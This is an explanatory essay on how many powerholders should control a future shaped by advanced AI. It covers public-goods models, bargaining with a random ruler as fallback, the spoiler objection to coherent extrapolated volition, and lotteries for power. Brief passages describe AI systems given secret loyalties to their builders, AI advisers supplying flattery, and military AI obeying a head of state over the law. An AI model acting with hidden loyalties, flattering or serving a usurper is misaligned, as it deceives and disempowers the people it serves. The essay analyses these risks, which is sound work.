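Suppose a million people own one galaxy each. Each person values a galaxy full of copies of themselves at 1, a galaxy full of flourishing civilisations at 1/1,000, and a galaxy full of copies of other people at 0. If they act separately, each fills their own galaxy with copies of themselves and gets 1. If they agree to fill all million galaxies with flourishing civilisations, each gets 1,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 1,000. If they draw lots for all the galaxies, the winner fills them with copies of themselves and gets 1,000,000, but each person has only a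 one-in-a-million chance of winning, so the draw has an expected value of 1 to each.

In general, if someone values the shared good at a fraction m of their private one, the agreement is worthwhile when N ≥ 1/m. This is the earlier threshold for compromises in another form. A single ruler has no reason to choose the shared good unless they value it more than their private project.

Forethought's essay *Moral public goods* also includes ordinary needs. Each person gets √x units of utility from spending x dollars on themselves, 0.025 units from each dollar spent on a private project, and five trillionths of a unit from each dollar anyone spends on the shared good. There is $100 trillion to spend in total.

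| Who decides | Personal needs | Private projects | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | almost $100 trillion | nothing |
| 10 billion people separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | nothing |
| 10 billion people together | $1 trillion | nothing | $99 trillion |

When 10 billion people agree to match each other, each dollar a person gives up puts $10 billion into the shared good. This is worth 0.05 to that person, twice as much as a dollar spent on a private project. The agreement would not work with fewer than 5 billion people. The second row shows that spreading power achieves nothing here unless people can act together.

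Paying for shared goods through voluntary agreements is difficult because everyone would prefer the others to pay. An agreement that takes effect only if everybody signs will fail if one person refuses. If it takes effect when 90 percent sign, each person will hope to be among the other 10 percent. With advanced technology, people might even alter their own minds to stop wanting the shared good, so that nobody would ask them to contribute. Forethought therefore favours governments that can tax people to pay for shared goods they have voted for, but then a great deal depends on who controls the government.

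Different assumptions can also reverse the result. Suppose each person wants only one unit of resources for themselves and values every unit of the shared good at 0.2. With 30 units, a single ruler keeps one and spends 29 on the shared good. If Ana, Ben and Cara have ten units each, each keeps one, leaving 27 for the shared good. If people always spend a fixed fraction of their wealth on shared goods, as many seem to do now, neither the number of rulers nor their ability to coordinate changes the amount spent on those goods.

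A single ruler might also support shared goods because of a theory called evidential cooperation in large worlds. If the universe contains many distant beings who reason as the ruler does, the ruler's decision to support goods they all value is evidence that they will decide the same way. A ruler who treats this evidence as a reason to act could prefer the shared good, however concentrated power is on Earth. But the ruler would have to accept a particular theory of rational choice and believe that such beings exist.

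People may also agree on the wrong things, such as excessive punishment of wrongdoers. And people who value the good of their own nation a hundred times as much as the good of everyone would prefer an agreement among a billion compatriots to one among 10 billion people.

### Critics and destroyers

A person who rules alone may hear only from people and AI systems that depend on them and tell them what they want to hear. If they shared power, the other rulers would be free to disagree with them. Forethought expects that having 10 to 100 rulers instead of one would bring most of this benefit, as long as they talk to each other and don't listen only to their own admirers.

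A larger group is also more likely to include someone whose rare values contain an insight that the others would accept if they heard a strong case. But one very curious ruler might get the same benefit by asking AI systems to make the best case for every known set of values and to invent millions of new ones. Forethought guesses that between 1 in 10 and 1 in 10,000 people would do this, so it sees little further benefit from having more than 10,000 powerholders.

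More rulers also mean a greater chance of including a destroyer, someone willing to ruin the future for everybody. This person need not be cruel. They might simply want to spread through space as fast as possible, wasting most of its resources, or be reckless enough to use a weapon that could destroy a galaxy as a bargaining threat. If one destroyer is enough to reduce the future's value to zero, and each powerholder is a destroyer with a small probability s, the expected value is approximately

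p/(p + q) × [1 − e^(−(p + q)N)] × e^(−sN).

The last factor is the chance that there are no destroyers. With p and q at 1 in 10,000 and s at 1 in 100,000, the best number of powerholders is about 15,000, and the expected value is 0.41. With a million powerholders, the expected value is practically zero.

Forethought's "wild guess" is that the destroyer rate, s, lies between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million. If p and q stay at 1 in 10,000, lowering s across that range raises the best number of rulers only from about 5,500 to about 50,000. It has a greater effect on the expected value at the best number, which rises from 0.19 to 0.50. Forethought gives this model less weight than the others because it doubts that one person could do so much damage. Other powerholders would probably foresee the danger and could, for example, demand proof of peaceful intentions before letting anyone leave the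 solar system.

### Ten thousand to a million rulers

Based on these models, Forethought estimates that the best number of powerholders is between 10,000 and a million. The estimate depends heavily on guesses about how common each kind of person is, and Forethought's best guess is that the true optimum is higher. The models leave out the unfairness of concentrated power and the likelihood that people who seize it are worse than average.

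They also assume that any two powerholders differ about as much as two random living people. People who seize power together are usually more alike. Ten thousand officials from one political movement might be little more varied than a handful of strangers. Forethought concludes that preventing takeovers by small groups using AI is especially important, compared with preventing milder concentrations of power such as growing inequality of wealth.

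A lottery would satisfy the assumption of variety much better than a takeover. If a group drew 10,000 names from the world's population instead of one, the people chosen would be about as varied as the model requires, and everyone would still have an equal chance of being chosen. The models are therefore a reason not to draw a single ruler, but they are not a reason to reject lotteries. They also do not show that the 10,000 people would keep the peace, make the necessary trades and prevent any one of them from taking over.

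### Would a secure ruler find the right values?

The number of rulers would matter much less if nearly everyone, given enough time and good advice, came to want the same future. In a summary of *Convergence and Compromise*, Will MacAskill writes that he has been surprised by how many people believe something like this and think even a single world ruler would have a good chance of creating a near-best future. He and Moorhouse disagree with them.

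People agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but this may be because they are useful for almost any purpose. People could stop agreeing once technology lets them pursue their final goals directly. A life designed for the greatest pleasure might look nothing like one designed to satisfy the most desires. People also conform under pressure, but a ruler with no equals would feel little of it. For example, the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, when the US government was trying to end the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

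MacAskill and Moorhouse also think that people have barely begun to reflect, so moral views that are close together now may end up far apart, just as two people who leave the same spot in different directions are still close after ten metres but may not be after a hundred miles. Past moral progress is only weak evidence that people's views would converge, because much of it came from oppressed groups who fought for their own interests. Chickens cannot do this, and neither could artificial minds designed to enjoy servitude.

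Better advice might not be enough either. Politicians tend to choose advisers who share their outlook, and a ruler could do the same with AI systems. A ruler could also hear a good argument and ignore it. Similarly, someone who suspects that years of ethical reflection would lead them to spend their money on strangers will probably still buy their partner a birthday present. Great wealth doesn't reliably make people generous. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, around 6 percent of what their fortunes would earn at a 5 percent return.

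Their broadest argument applies whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, they may seem so strange that people who learn them do not want to act on them. If there are not, people who start with different intuitions have little reason to reach the same moral views. Even two people who want to create as much pleasure as possible would have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of mind can have them. MacAskill puts the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at roughly 5 to 10 percent of what it could be.

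Other writers on AI are more hopeful about a single ruler. They argue that past rulers behaved badly largely because they feared losing power, needed their subjects' labour and wealth, and were poorly informed. In the late 1950s, for example, a Soviet regional official promised to triple meat production and met his target by slaughtering so many animals that later output collapsed. A ruler with secure power and honest, highly capable AI systems would have no rivals to fear and could make everyone rich at almost no cost. Most people wish others more good than harm, so over decades or centuries such a ruler might become kinder and wiser.

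Sceptics answer that removing danger also removes much of what makes people question themselves. A three-year-old who got everything they asked for, and faced only the difficulties they chose, would probably not grow into a wise adult. Rulers often prefer flattery, and an AI system built to obey could supply it without limit. Unaccountable rulers also have a poor record. Leopold II of Belgium treated Belgians well while his regime in the Congo committed atrocities. Optimists reply that Leopold wanted rubber, and a ruler with advanced AI would not need people to harvest it. But a ruler who no longer finds people useful also has one less reason to keep them alive.

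The optimists have a stronger case for predicting a decent life for the ruler's subjects than for predicting a near-best future. A ruler needs only a little goodwill to share enormous wealth, but would need the right values and a strong commitment to them to use distant galaxies well. The hopeful argument also depends on the ruler being secure, which a ruler with thousands of competitors would not be. Some optimists prefer one ruler to many because competition might make everyone behave worse.

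Forethought's model can show how much the number of rulers matters. Suppose there is some chance that any ruler would converge on the right values, in which case the future is worth 1 however many rulers there are. Otherwise, suppose bodhisattvas and rivals each make up 1 in 10,000 possible rulers.

| Chance that rulers converge | One ruler | 10,000 rulers | Loss from conflict that would make them equal |
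|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0001 | 0.43 | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.55 | 63% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 30% |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.94 | 5% |

Someone who thinks convergence is unlikely should accept a lot of conflict in exchange for more rulers, while someone who is 90 percent sure of it should accept very little. But the results in the table also depend on rivals being rare. If one person in ten is a rival and the chance of convergence is 20 percent, 10,000 rulers are worth only 0.0007 more than one, so a single ruler would be better if conflict destroyed even half a percent of the future's value.

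## Why a few hostile people can dominate when a random ruler is the fallback

Ana, Ben and Cara could agree to bargain first and draw lots only if they fail to reach a deal. The draw would then be their fallback, and each of them would compare any proposed deal with it.

The draw is worth about 33 to each of the three people. They will all agree on d if it is worth 60, but will refuse it and draw lots if it is worth only 10. Unlike the maximal lottery, bargaining seems to reach good compromises without imposing bad ones.

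### Replacing a contest with a deal

Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, makes a similar argument about rivals who would otherwise fight. In his example, deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, while animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them, even if most habitats disappear. Both sides are racing to control an AI powerful enough to decide the future, and each has a 50 percent chance of winning. Each side values winning at 100 and losing at 0, so its expected value from the race is 50.

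But the ecologists may care more about large animals and the variety of species than about the number of insects. If the welfarists removed the animals the ecologists would miss least and kept some of everything else, each side might get 60 for certain.

The terms of a compromise between rivals depend on what each side expects from the contest. A side with an 80 percent chance of winning would turn down a deal worth 60 percent of what it would gain by winning. Tomasik concedes that in such compromises "might makes right." A fair draw would change this, because people's bargaining positions would no longer depend on their wealth or weapons. It would also let both sides know the odds. Tomasik suggests that rivals may fail to compromise because they disagree about who would win. If both sides thought they had a 70 percent chance, both would refuse the 60 percent deal.

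People who value controlling everything more than twice as much as controlling half would still prefer a 50% chance of controlling everything to an equal split, but Tomasik thinks such people are rare.

### A parliament of moral theories

In *Moral uncertainty* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes how a person should act when unsure which moral theory is right, with a random ruler as the fallback. The person imagines a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what they decide.

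Under ordinary majority voting, delegates for a theory with 51 percent of the seats could ignore the rest. Bostrom therefore has the delegates act as if each option's chance of winning equalled its share of the votes, although the option with the most votes actually wins. If someone gives egoism a probability of 90 percent and utilitarianism 10 percent, the parliament will mostly serve that person's own interests, but it might also donate part of their income to a cause that utilitarians consider extremely important.

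Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, develop the idea with the example of Kira, who is choosing her dinner. She gives 40 percent of her credence to the theory that only human welfare matters, which favours the pork pie because she would enjoy it most. The other 60 percent is split among three theories on which eating the pie is wrong. On one of these, which has 10 percent, eating the linguine with clams is also wrong. None of the theories counts strongly against the lentil curry.

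Kira would order the pie if she followed her most probable theory, and the linguine if she picked the dish most likely to be permissible. In the parliament, however, every vote for either dish seems to raise the chance of a meal that some delegates abhor, so they have a reason to offer concessions. Newberry and Ord think the delegates would most plausibly agree on the curry.

If the delegates could not agree, each would vote for their own theory's favourite option and expect a random dictatorship. Newberry and Ord avoid that name because a delegate who has bargained may vote for a compromise, which a dictator would not do. They admit that real politicians would realise the lottery was fake, but imaginary delegates can be assumed not to know. They suggest dealing with the delegates' reasons to lie in the same way. Ana, Ben and Cara, as real people, would have to face a real draw and could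 lie about what they want.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, predict the delegates' agreement with a standard tool from economics, the Nash bargaining solution. With two parties, it picks the deal that makes this product as large as possible:

(u₁ − f₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − f₂)^p₂,

where u is what the deal is worth to a party, f is what the fallback is worth to it and p is its share of the delegates. A party that would gain little from a deal has a strong bargaining position, because it can afford to walk away. The choice of fallback therefore matters a great deal. A random ruler is one of several that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider, and they find none of them uniquely compelling.

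### Using the draw to set a scale

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong uses the same draw without any bargaining. He wants to add up utility functions that have no common scale. For each one, he finds the gap between the best result it could get and what it would expect from the draw, and he divides by that gap:

scaled value = U(option) / (U from the best policy − expected U from the draw).

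The option with the highest total wins. For Ana, Ben and Cara, the gap is 100 − 33⅓ = 66⅔ each. If option d is worth 60 to each of them, it scores 180/66⅔ = 2.7, while a, b and c score 1.5 each. If d were worth only 10 to each, it would score 0.45 and lose.

Armstrong had favoured measuring the gap from a policy that acts at random. But a random policy includes things that nobody wants, and its value can change if somebody lists the same option twice. The draw has neither problem, but it can count a majority's size twice. Suppose nine people want one thing, a tenth wants another, and each values their own favourite at 1 and the other at 0. The draw already gives the nine an expected value of 0.9, so their gap is 0.1, and dividing by it multiplies their values by ten. The tenth person's gap is 0.9, so dividing by it multiplies that person's values by only about 1.1. Together the nine have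 81 times the tenth person's weight, compared with nine times if the values weren't divided by the gaps.

### What one percent can demand

Bostrom's parliament is also part of a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, for what a superintelligent AI should do. Arbital's online article *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* explains the proposal. The AI would act on the wishes people would share if they knew everything it knew, could consider all the arguments and understood themselves perfectly.

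The article uses the parliament to explain why this need not be a simple majority vote. A few people with strong wishes may outweigh many with weak ones. For example, most people would gain little from hurting animals, so a small group that strongly objected should be able to prevent it.

Thomas Cederborg noticed that the parliament also gives extra power to people with a strong wish to hurt others, and Yudkowsky added his objection to the article in 2023. A spoiler is a person who truly prefers that others be badly off. Suppose that 1 percent of people are spoilers, and that the hell they would create for everyone else is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. If a good future is worth 1 and an empty one is worth 0, an ordinary person's fallback is

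0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01.

An ordinary person would therefore prefer an empty future to the draw. The spoilers can demand all the resources in the universe in return for not creating hell, and everyone else will be better off accepting. Yudkowsky says they can "steal the entire future." Holding the draw would give the group a 99 percent chance of a good future, but ordinary people may give up that chance entirely by bargaining to avoid the other 1 percent.

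More generally, if a fraction s of people are spoilers and hell is h times as bad as a good future is good, the fallback is worth

(1 − s) − sh = 1 − s(1 + h).

Ordinary people would give up as much as s(1 + h) of the future to avoid the draw. With h = 100, that is up to 101 times the spoilers' share of the population, so spoilers who made up one person in a thousand could demand about 10 percent of the future.

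In Cederborg's own example, the rest of the population does even worse. A few fanatics want everyone else punished as severely as possible, but would accept a milder punishment if it were guaranteed. Suppose the fanatics are 1 percent of the population, and that for everyone else a good future is worth 1 and the worst punishment is worth −1,000. The fallback is worth 0.99 − 10 = −9.01 to everyone else, so they would agree to a guaranteed future worth −9. A very capable AI could always think of a worse punishment, so there is almost no limit to how bad a future they might accept.

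The fanatics in this example really want to create hell. Someone who was only bluffing would choose something else after winning the draw, so an AI that knew people's real preferences would ignore the threat. A ban on threats would not stop the fanatics, because they would create hell even if the prospect frightened nobody.

This danger is easy to miss when the delegates represent moral theories, because it would be strange for someone to believe a theory whose goal was to bring about whatever other theories consider bad. But when the delegates represent billions of people, some of those people will almost certainly want others to suffer.

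### How much the spoilers would get

Yudkowsky's calculation gives the most that ordinary people would concede. They might concede less, depending on how the two sides divide the gains from a deal and what the spoilers would settle for.

Suppose the spoilers value controlling everything without creating hell as much as they value creating it, and do not care what others do with whatever the spoilers don't control. Creating hell is worth 1 to them, so their fallback is worth 0.01. The table uses the Nash solution with weights of 0.99 for ordinary people and 0.01 for spoilers.

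| How many times as bad hell is as a good future is good | Ordinary person's fallback | Most that ordinary people would give up | Spoilers' share under the Nash solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 2% | 1% |
| 100 | −0.01 | everything | 2% |
| 1,000 | −9.01 | everything | 11% |
| 10,000 | −99.01 | everything | everything |

With Yudkowsky's numbers, these spoilers would get only 2 percent of the future, but spoilers who cared about little except hell would get more. If they valued hell fifty times as much as controlling everything without it, they would turn down any share smaller than half. If they valued it a hundred times as much, they would insist on everything. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt likewise find that a moral theory's delegates, with only 1 percent of the seats, can get their way if failing to agree would be disastrous by the rival theory's standards and only slightly bad by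 their own.

Armstrong's method can also favour the spoilers, even though it involves no bargaining. If hell is 10,000 times as bad as a good future is good, ordinary people's gap grows to about 100, so a good future counts for only a hundredth of a unit for each of them. The spoilers' gap is 0.99. When the totals are weighted by population, giving everything to the spoilers scores slightly higher than a good future for everyone else.

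The people who want to do the most harm would still get the best terms, even if they would not always take the whole future. Cederborg imagines two animal rights campaigners. Todd wants animals not to suffer, while Jeff wants to punish everyone who would still eat meat after hearing all the arguments. Jeff would have far more influence than Todd, because other people have more to fear if Jeff wins the draw.

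Some people doubt that the objection matters in practice. They expect that hardly anyone would still want to torture others after careful reflection, and suggest that future minds could be designed to feel happiness as intensely as suffering. If hell were only as bad as a good future is good, spoilers would have to be half of the population before the fallback's expected value fell to zero. But if hell could be 10,000 times as bad, one spoiler in 10,000 people would be enough. Nobody knows how many people would remain cruel after reflection, so it would be reckless to rely on there being fewer than one in 10,000.

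### Bargaining gives people reasons to lie

Although the draw itself is strategy-proof, bargaining with the draw as the fallback is not. Suppose another compromise, g, is worth 80 to Ana and 50 each to Ben and Cara, while d is worth 60 to each of the three. They have equal weights and use the Nash solution to choose a single option. Compared with the draw, d gives each of them a gain of 26⅔, and the product of the three gains is about 19,000. The gains from g are 46⅔, 16⅔ and 16⅔, with a product of about 13,000. Since d has the larger product, they choose it if everyone is honest.

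If Ana claims that d is worth only 40 to her, the product for d falls to about 4,700. The group then chooses g, and she gets 80 instead of 60. Ben and Cara may also have favourite compromises. If all three claim that only their own preferred deal is better than the draw, no deal is acceptable to everyone, and they draw lots for an expected value of 33 each.

Ana can also exaggerate how much she likes the fallback. If she claims that b and c are worth 50 each, the draw appears worth 66⅔ to her, more than d is. The others must then offer her something better or risk losing the deal.

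Pretending to be a spoiler may be even more effective. If the others cannot tell who is lying, a harmless person can get a larger share by claiming that they would make everyone miserable if they won. An AI that knew what people wanted would not reward the liars, but it would still give a larger share to people who really would make everyone miserable.

### Other fallbacks

Yudkowsky accepts Cederborg's objection and calls it a "more-than-sufficient reason" not to use a random ruler as the fallback. He adds that anyone who can't reliably see this problem, possibly including himself, is not smart enough to implement coherent extrapolated volition. Bostrom published his trick in 2009, fourteen years before Yudkowsky added the correction.

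If majority rule replaced the draw, the spoilers would lose their leverage as long as they were few. But 51 percent of the population could then do whatever they liked to the other 49 percent, which is the problem Bostrom's trick was meant to solve.

Another possibility is to allow only deals that make nobody worse off. Cederborg replies that no deal would ever qualify, because whatever a powerful AI does, even if it does nothing, will make somebody among billions of people worse off.

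If nothing happens when people fail to agree, spoilers cannot use the threat of hell as leverage. But everyone then has a veto, and a spoiler who hates to see others happy could block a good future until the others made enough concessions. This fallback is also unavailable if somebody will gain lasting control whether or not people agree.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also consider a fallback that gives each party its own worst available result, which for ordinary people would be hell. They prove that with two parties and only two basic options, the Nash solution with this fallback gives the same probabilities as the draw. If the options were a good future and hell, the agreement would therefore include a 1 percent chance of hell.

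Dividing resources equally doesn't solve the problem either. The spoilers would get 1 percent of the resources, and under Yudkowsky's numbers they can do 100 times as much harm per unit as others can do good. For someone who cares equally about what happens everywhere, the result is again worth 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01. Whether people draw lots or divide resources, they need some limit on what anyone may do to others.

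The group could exclude spoilers, and few people would object to excluding someone who wanted to torture everybody. But somebody would have to decide who counted as a spoiler, and people might fight over that decision.

Cederborg suggests ignoring certain preferences without excluding the people who hold them. The AI should consider a preference about Steve only if it expresses concern for Steve's well-being or Steve would approve of its being considered. The wish to put Steve in hell meets neither condition, so the spoilers can no longer threaten him with it. The same rule protects everyone else.

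This rule also limits what a well-meaning majority can do. In another of Cederborg's examples, Dave likes to crack his knuckles, and everyone else wants the AI to make him stop enjoying it. An AI that followed the group's wishes would do so, but one that followed Cederborg's rule would leave him alone. Cederborg concludes that no AI can both follow the will of a group and give each person a real say over preferences that concern them.

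He thinks such a say is necessary for safety but far from sufficient, and it is often unclear whether a proposal provides it. A strict version of the rule would ignore neighbours' wish to lock up a murderer if he did not approve of it, since the wish is hardly a concern for his well-being. The rule could also fail to protect people who do not exist yet. If it covers only people alive during the bargaining, a spoiler could create new people to torture without needing their approval.

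## Whether a fair draw for lasting control would be acceptable

A group can deny spoilers their bargaining power by holding the draw without negotiating first, but it must then accept a small chance that a spoiler will win. Suppose someone proposes such a draw to choose one person as lasting ruler of the whole world.

### Drawing lots instead of fighting

The proposal makes most sense if somebody is going to have lasting control, that control can't be divided, and the alternative is a fight. A uniform draw gives each faction a chance in proportion to its numbers, however rich or well armed it is. Nobody can improve their chance with a false report, because nobody has to report anything. A draw also leaves the prize almost intact, while a fight may destroy much of it. If Ana, Ben and Cara are equally strong, control is worth 100 to the winner, and a fight would destroy 30 percent of that value,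 each of them expects about 23 from the fight and about 33 from the draw.

The law has sometimes favoured lots in desperate situations. Amar cites a US case from 1842 about an overloaded lifeboat. The court held that if some passengers have to die so that others can live, the people on board must choose them by lot where conditions permit, and the majority may not vote the minority overboard.

Not knowing who will win can also make people fairer to each other. At the convention that wrote the US Constitution, James Wilson proposed that electors drawn by lot from the national legislature should choose the president, because nobody could plot with electors whose names they did not know. Amar expects a similar benefit from drawing ballots in legislative elections, because a local majority that might lose the next draw has a reason to treat the minority well.

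Before a single draw for lasting control, each person is likely to lose, so everyone has a reason to agree on protections for the losers. After the draw, the winner no longer has that reason. The protections therefore have to be in place beforehand, and somebody has to be able to enforce them afterwards. But a ruler who has to obey them does not control everything, so the group can make the draw more acceptable only by giving the winner less power.

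### Equal chances and equal standing

An equal chance of ruling does not make people equal once one of them rules. If a hundred people drew lots to decide which of them would own the other ninety-nine, the ninety-nine would be slaves even if the draw were perfectly fair. A draw for lasting control differs from a coin toss between two patients who need the same kidney, because its losers, and later their children, have to obey the winner.

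The losers can still have a complaint even if they had the same chance as the winner. A reviewer of *The Luck of the Draw* points out that a group can be justified in holding a lottery that nevertheless leads to an injustice, because the loser is worse off through sheer bad luck. The justification for drawing lots does not extend to everything the winner later does to the losers.

People out of power usually keep some standing because they can do something about those in power. Zakaras, in *Lot and Democratic Representation*, observes that voters can hold their rulers somewhat accountable by removing them from office. This control is crude, since a government makes thousands of decisions and a voter has one vote. A pure lot removes even that control, because a bad official is as likely to win the next draw as a good one, and a lasting ruler does not have to face another draw.

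The ruler might still be kind and treat everyone as an equal. The subjects could then have better lives than most people today. But they would depend on the ruler's goodwill, and they could do nothing if it ended.

### People without a ticket

Before a group can give everyone an equal chance, it has to decide who "everyone" is. Amar, drawing on work by Henry Greely, calls this one of the most problematic stages of most lotteries, because whoever defines the pool can defeat the purpose of the draw. Louisiana, for example, excluded women from jury service until the Supreme Court struck the rule down in 1975. Drawing jurors at random from a pool of men may treat those men fairly while still being unfair to women. Louisiana could correct its pool, but a mistake in the pool for a lasting ruler would be permanent.

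Such a draw would leave out most of the people it affected. If eight billion living people held tickets and 800 billion people later lived under the winner or the winner's successors, only about 1 percent of those affected would have had a chance to rule. Animals would have no chance either, though a ruler could decide how billions of them live.

The group could give future people tickets and name trustees to rule on their behalf if one of those tickets won. If tickets were given out in proportion to numbers, a trustee would win 99 percent of the time in this example. Living people would have to choose the trustees, so they would again have to argue about who should rule. They would also have to guess how many future people there will be, which depends partly on who wins. A trustee for animals is easier to imagine, but an animal would gain more from a firm ban on cruelty than from a tiny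 chance that its trustee will rule.

Some people think the living may reasonably keep control for themselves. In a debate about how to divide resources after advanced AI arrives, one defender of equal shares for everyone now alive argued that people who care about future generations can provide for them out of their own shares. A critic replied that anyone who did not know whether they would be born early or late would not want the early people to have everything. The defender saw no reason to imagine not knowing this, since later people may be very different from us.

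This defence of equal shares does not apply to the draw, because Ben has no share to spend on future people if Cara has won everything. Future people would depend entirely on whether the winner happened to care about them.

### Agreeing to a ruler nobody can remove

Perhaps the losers have consented. If everyone voted to hold the draw, they chose the procedure and should accept its result.

Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, examines a weaker version of this problem. He imagines an AI system that designs better laws than politicians do and reflects what the public wants. The citizens eventually vote in a referendum to let it make all policy. Slater thinks something is still missing, because the citizens no longer authorise the decisions that govern them. He compares them to an employer with an assistant. If the assistant orders new furniture without being told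 to, the employer can feel wronged, even if the employer would have ordered the same furniture later. If the employer has allowed the assistant to decide such things, the assistant does no wrong, but the employer still has not made the decision.

Voting to hold the draw gives a stranger this kind of general permission. Slater argues that people cannot authorise a decision unless they know enough about it. Voters who agree to a draw know the odds but not who will win, what that person will want or what they will become after decades of absolute power. An employer can also withdraw the permission or dismiss the assistant, while those who lose the draw can do neither.

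Among billions of people, some would refuse to take part in the draw, and they could not move somewhere outside the ruler's control. A majority that held the draw anyway would be imposing it on them. People born later would never have voted.

Most people today live under a constitution they never agreed to, and many cannot leave their country. But in a working democracy they can vote against the government, campaign to amend the constitution and persuade others to join them, and their opposition may have some effect. A draw for limited power over a limited period would preserve these options, so consent to it would be much easier to defend.

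### Whether people would accept the result

Even a legitimate draw is useless if the losers ignore it. Suppose ruling is worth 100 to someone, losing a fight for power is worth 0, and living under another person's rule is worth L on average. Among billions of people, each person's chance of winning the draw is negligible, so the draw is worth about L to everyone. Someone with a chance q of winning a fight expects 100q from fighting, or less if the fight destroys part of the prize. If they care only about their own results, they will prefer the draw only when L is greater than what they expect from fighting.

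If the losers of the draw get nothing, anyone with even a one in a million chance of seizing control would rather fight. If the losers can expect lives worth 20, only someone with more than a 20 percent chance would. Powerful people therefore have little reason to value an equal chance, and protections for the losers would do more to keep the powerful from fighting. Those protections would have to be credible, because a promise the winner can break does not improve what the losers can expect.

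The draw would also need an enforcer strong enough to hand complete control to the winner and stop everyone else from taking it. An organisation that can do this already has that control, at least until the draw. If it can be trusted to give up control to a stranger, it could probably be trusted to set up something better than a single ruler.

The draw makes more sense if several rivals can block one another but none can yet rule alone. They could enforce the result together, but as long as that balance lasts, they could also enforce a division of power. The draw is the better choice only if they expect the balance to collapse soon and cannot find a way to divide what they have. This is possible, but it covers far fewer cases than the claim that someone is bound to rule suggests.

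Even a winner whom everybody accepted might not be in charge. 80,000 Hours warns that developers may be able to give AI systems secret loyalties, so that they appear to work normally but serve a particular person or group. These loyalties could also be passed on to later systems. A schoolteacher who won the draw would depend on AI systems for advice and defence, and would have no way of checking them. If the systems were secretly loyal to the person who built them, that person would make the decisions, even though the public had seen a fair draw.

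### Seizing power is not a lottery

People who seize power are not a random sample of the population. People sometimes overlook this when they argue that a future dictator will probably be fairly decent because most people are. The argument may hold for a ruler chosen by lot.

People who seize power usually have to want it, be close to it already and be willing to break the rules. 80,000 Hours describes several ways in which AI could help them. A head of state might order military AI systems to obey him instead of the law, a company's leaders might build secret loyalties into its AI systems, or an attacker might hack a country's weapons. Most members of the public could not do any of these things, and most would not try.

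A small difference in the population can therefore become a large difference among rulers. Suppose 1 percent of people would rule viciously, and that they are 50 times as likely as others to try to seize power and succeed. Then the chance that a successful usurper is vicious is

(0.01 × 50) / (0.01 × 50 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 34 percent.

In a uniform draw, the chance is 1 percent. Nobody knows the real figures, but the direction of the difference is hard to dispute. Carvalho (2025) similarly argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that choosing officials at random is better than negative selection.

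Someone who tries to seize power does not have the same chance of being a good ruler as someone chosen by lot, because they are the kind of person who would try. This is a reason to prefer a draw to a seizure of power, but not to other alternatives. It also counts against anyone who says they may as well take control because somebody will.

### Many small draws

A group can give its members equal chances without producing one permanent winner. Amar's lottery voting does this by drawing one ballot in each electoral district. In a legislature of a hundred seats, a party with 5 percent support in every district has about a 90 percent chance of winning between two and eight seats. Its chance of winning none is less than 0.6 percent, and at the next election it gets another hundred draws. In a single draw for a ruler, the same party would have a 95 percent chance of winning nothing.

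Drawing ballots also preserves some accountability, because more votes mean a better chance of winning. In one of Amar's examples, a politician with 60 percent support can try to win over another 30 percent of the voters. The attempt has a 90 percent chance of succeeding and a 10 percent chance of losing half of the existing support. Under majority rule, the politician is already sure to win with 60 percent and will not risk it. Under lottery voting, the attempt raises the average chance of re-election from 60 to 84 percent.

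A party with 5 percent support would still have little power in the legislature, because Amar wants legislators to decide bills by majority vote. Its members would also seldom win twice in the same district, so they would have less experience than members of large parties. But they could speak, make deals and try again, which nobody could do after a draw for permanent control.

Athens drew people rather than ballots, choosing council members, jurors and minor officials by lot. Each of its ten tribes ran the city's government for about 35 days a year. Venice, Florence and the cities of Lombardy combined lots with elections. Carvalho explains that one purpose was to balance the representation of different groups and keep the political system stable. The equality extended only to those in the pool, which excluded the slaves on whom the Athenian economy depended.

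Modern proposals usually give a random group one limited task. The philosopher Alexander Guerrero would replace a general legislature with separate ones for subjects such as farming or defence. As Slater describes the plan, each would have about 300 members chosen by lot for three years, with a hundred replaced every year. A member would have too little power, for too short a time, to be worth bribing. Twenty such legislatures in a country with 50 million adults would need 2,000 new members a year. Over fifty years, about one adult in 500 would serve, compared with one in a million if the country drew one ruler a year.

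Critics doubt that random members would be as independent as Guerrero hopes. Lachlan Umbers argues that rich people could pay for favourable research by the experts who advise members, and that inexperienced members may be easier to influence. Cristina Lafont objects that such a system is still rule by a minority, even if the minority resembles the population. Everyone has an equal chance of joining the legislature, but those outside it have lost a vote they used to have, which is a milder form of the problem with a ruler chosen by lot.

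One answer is to combine lots with elections. *Addressing the Limitations of Election and Sortition With Jury-Based Deliberative Democracy* (2025), a draft paper, warns that existing designs for randomly selected bodies could make them as polarised, insular and corrupt as elected legislatures. It proposes large juries that meet for a short time and choose among bills and appointees put forward by elected politicians. Voters would keep their power over the politicians, who would not have the final say.

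Carvalho recommends drawing some legislators and minor officials by lot to protect democracy from a small elite that controls AI. He accepts that this may reduce expertise and accountability, but thinks that AI will make human expertise less important than guarding the public's interests. The proposal has to be adopted early, though, because once an elite no longer needs workers, taxpayers or soldiers, a legislature of random citizens may have no more power over it than an elected one.

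### Drawing a new ruler every year

The group might prefer to have one ruler at a time, chosen by a new draw at regular intervals. *Justice by Lottery* (1992) argues that regularly reallocating many goods at random, including political power, would be fairer and more democratic than the way liberal democracies distribute them.

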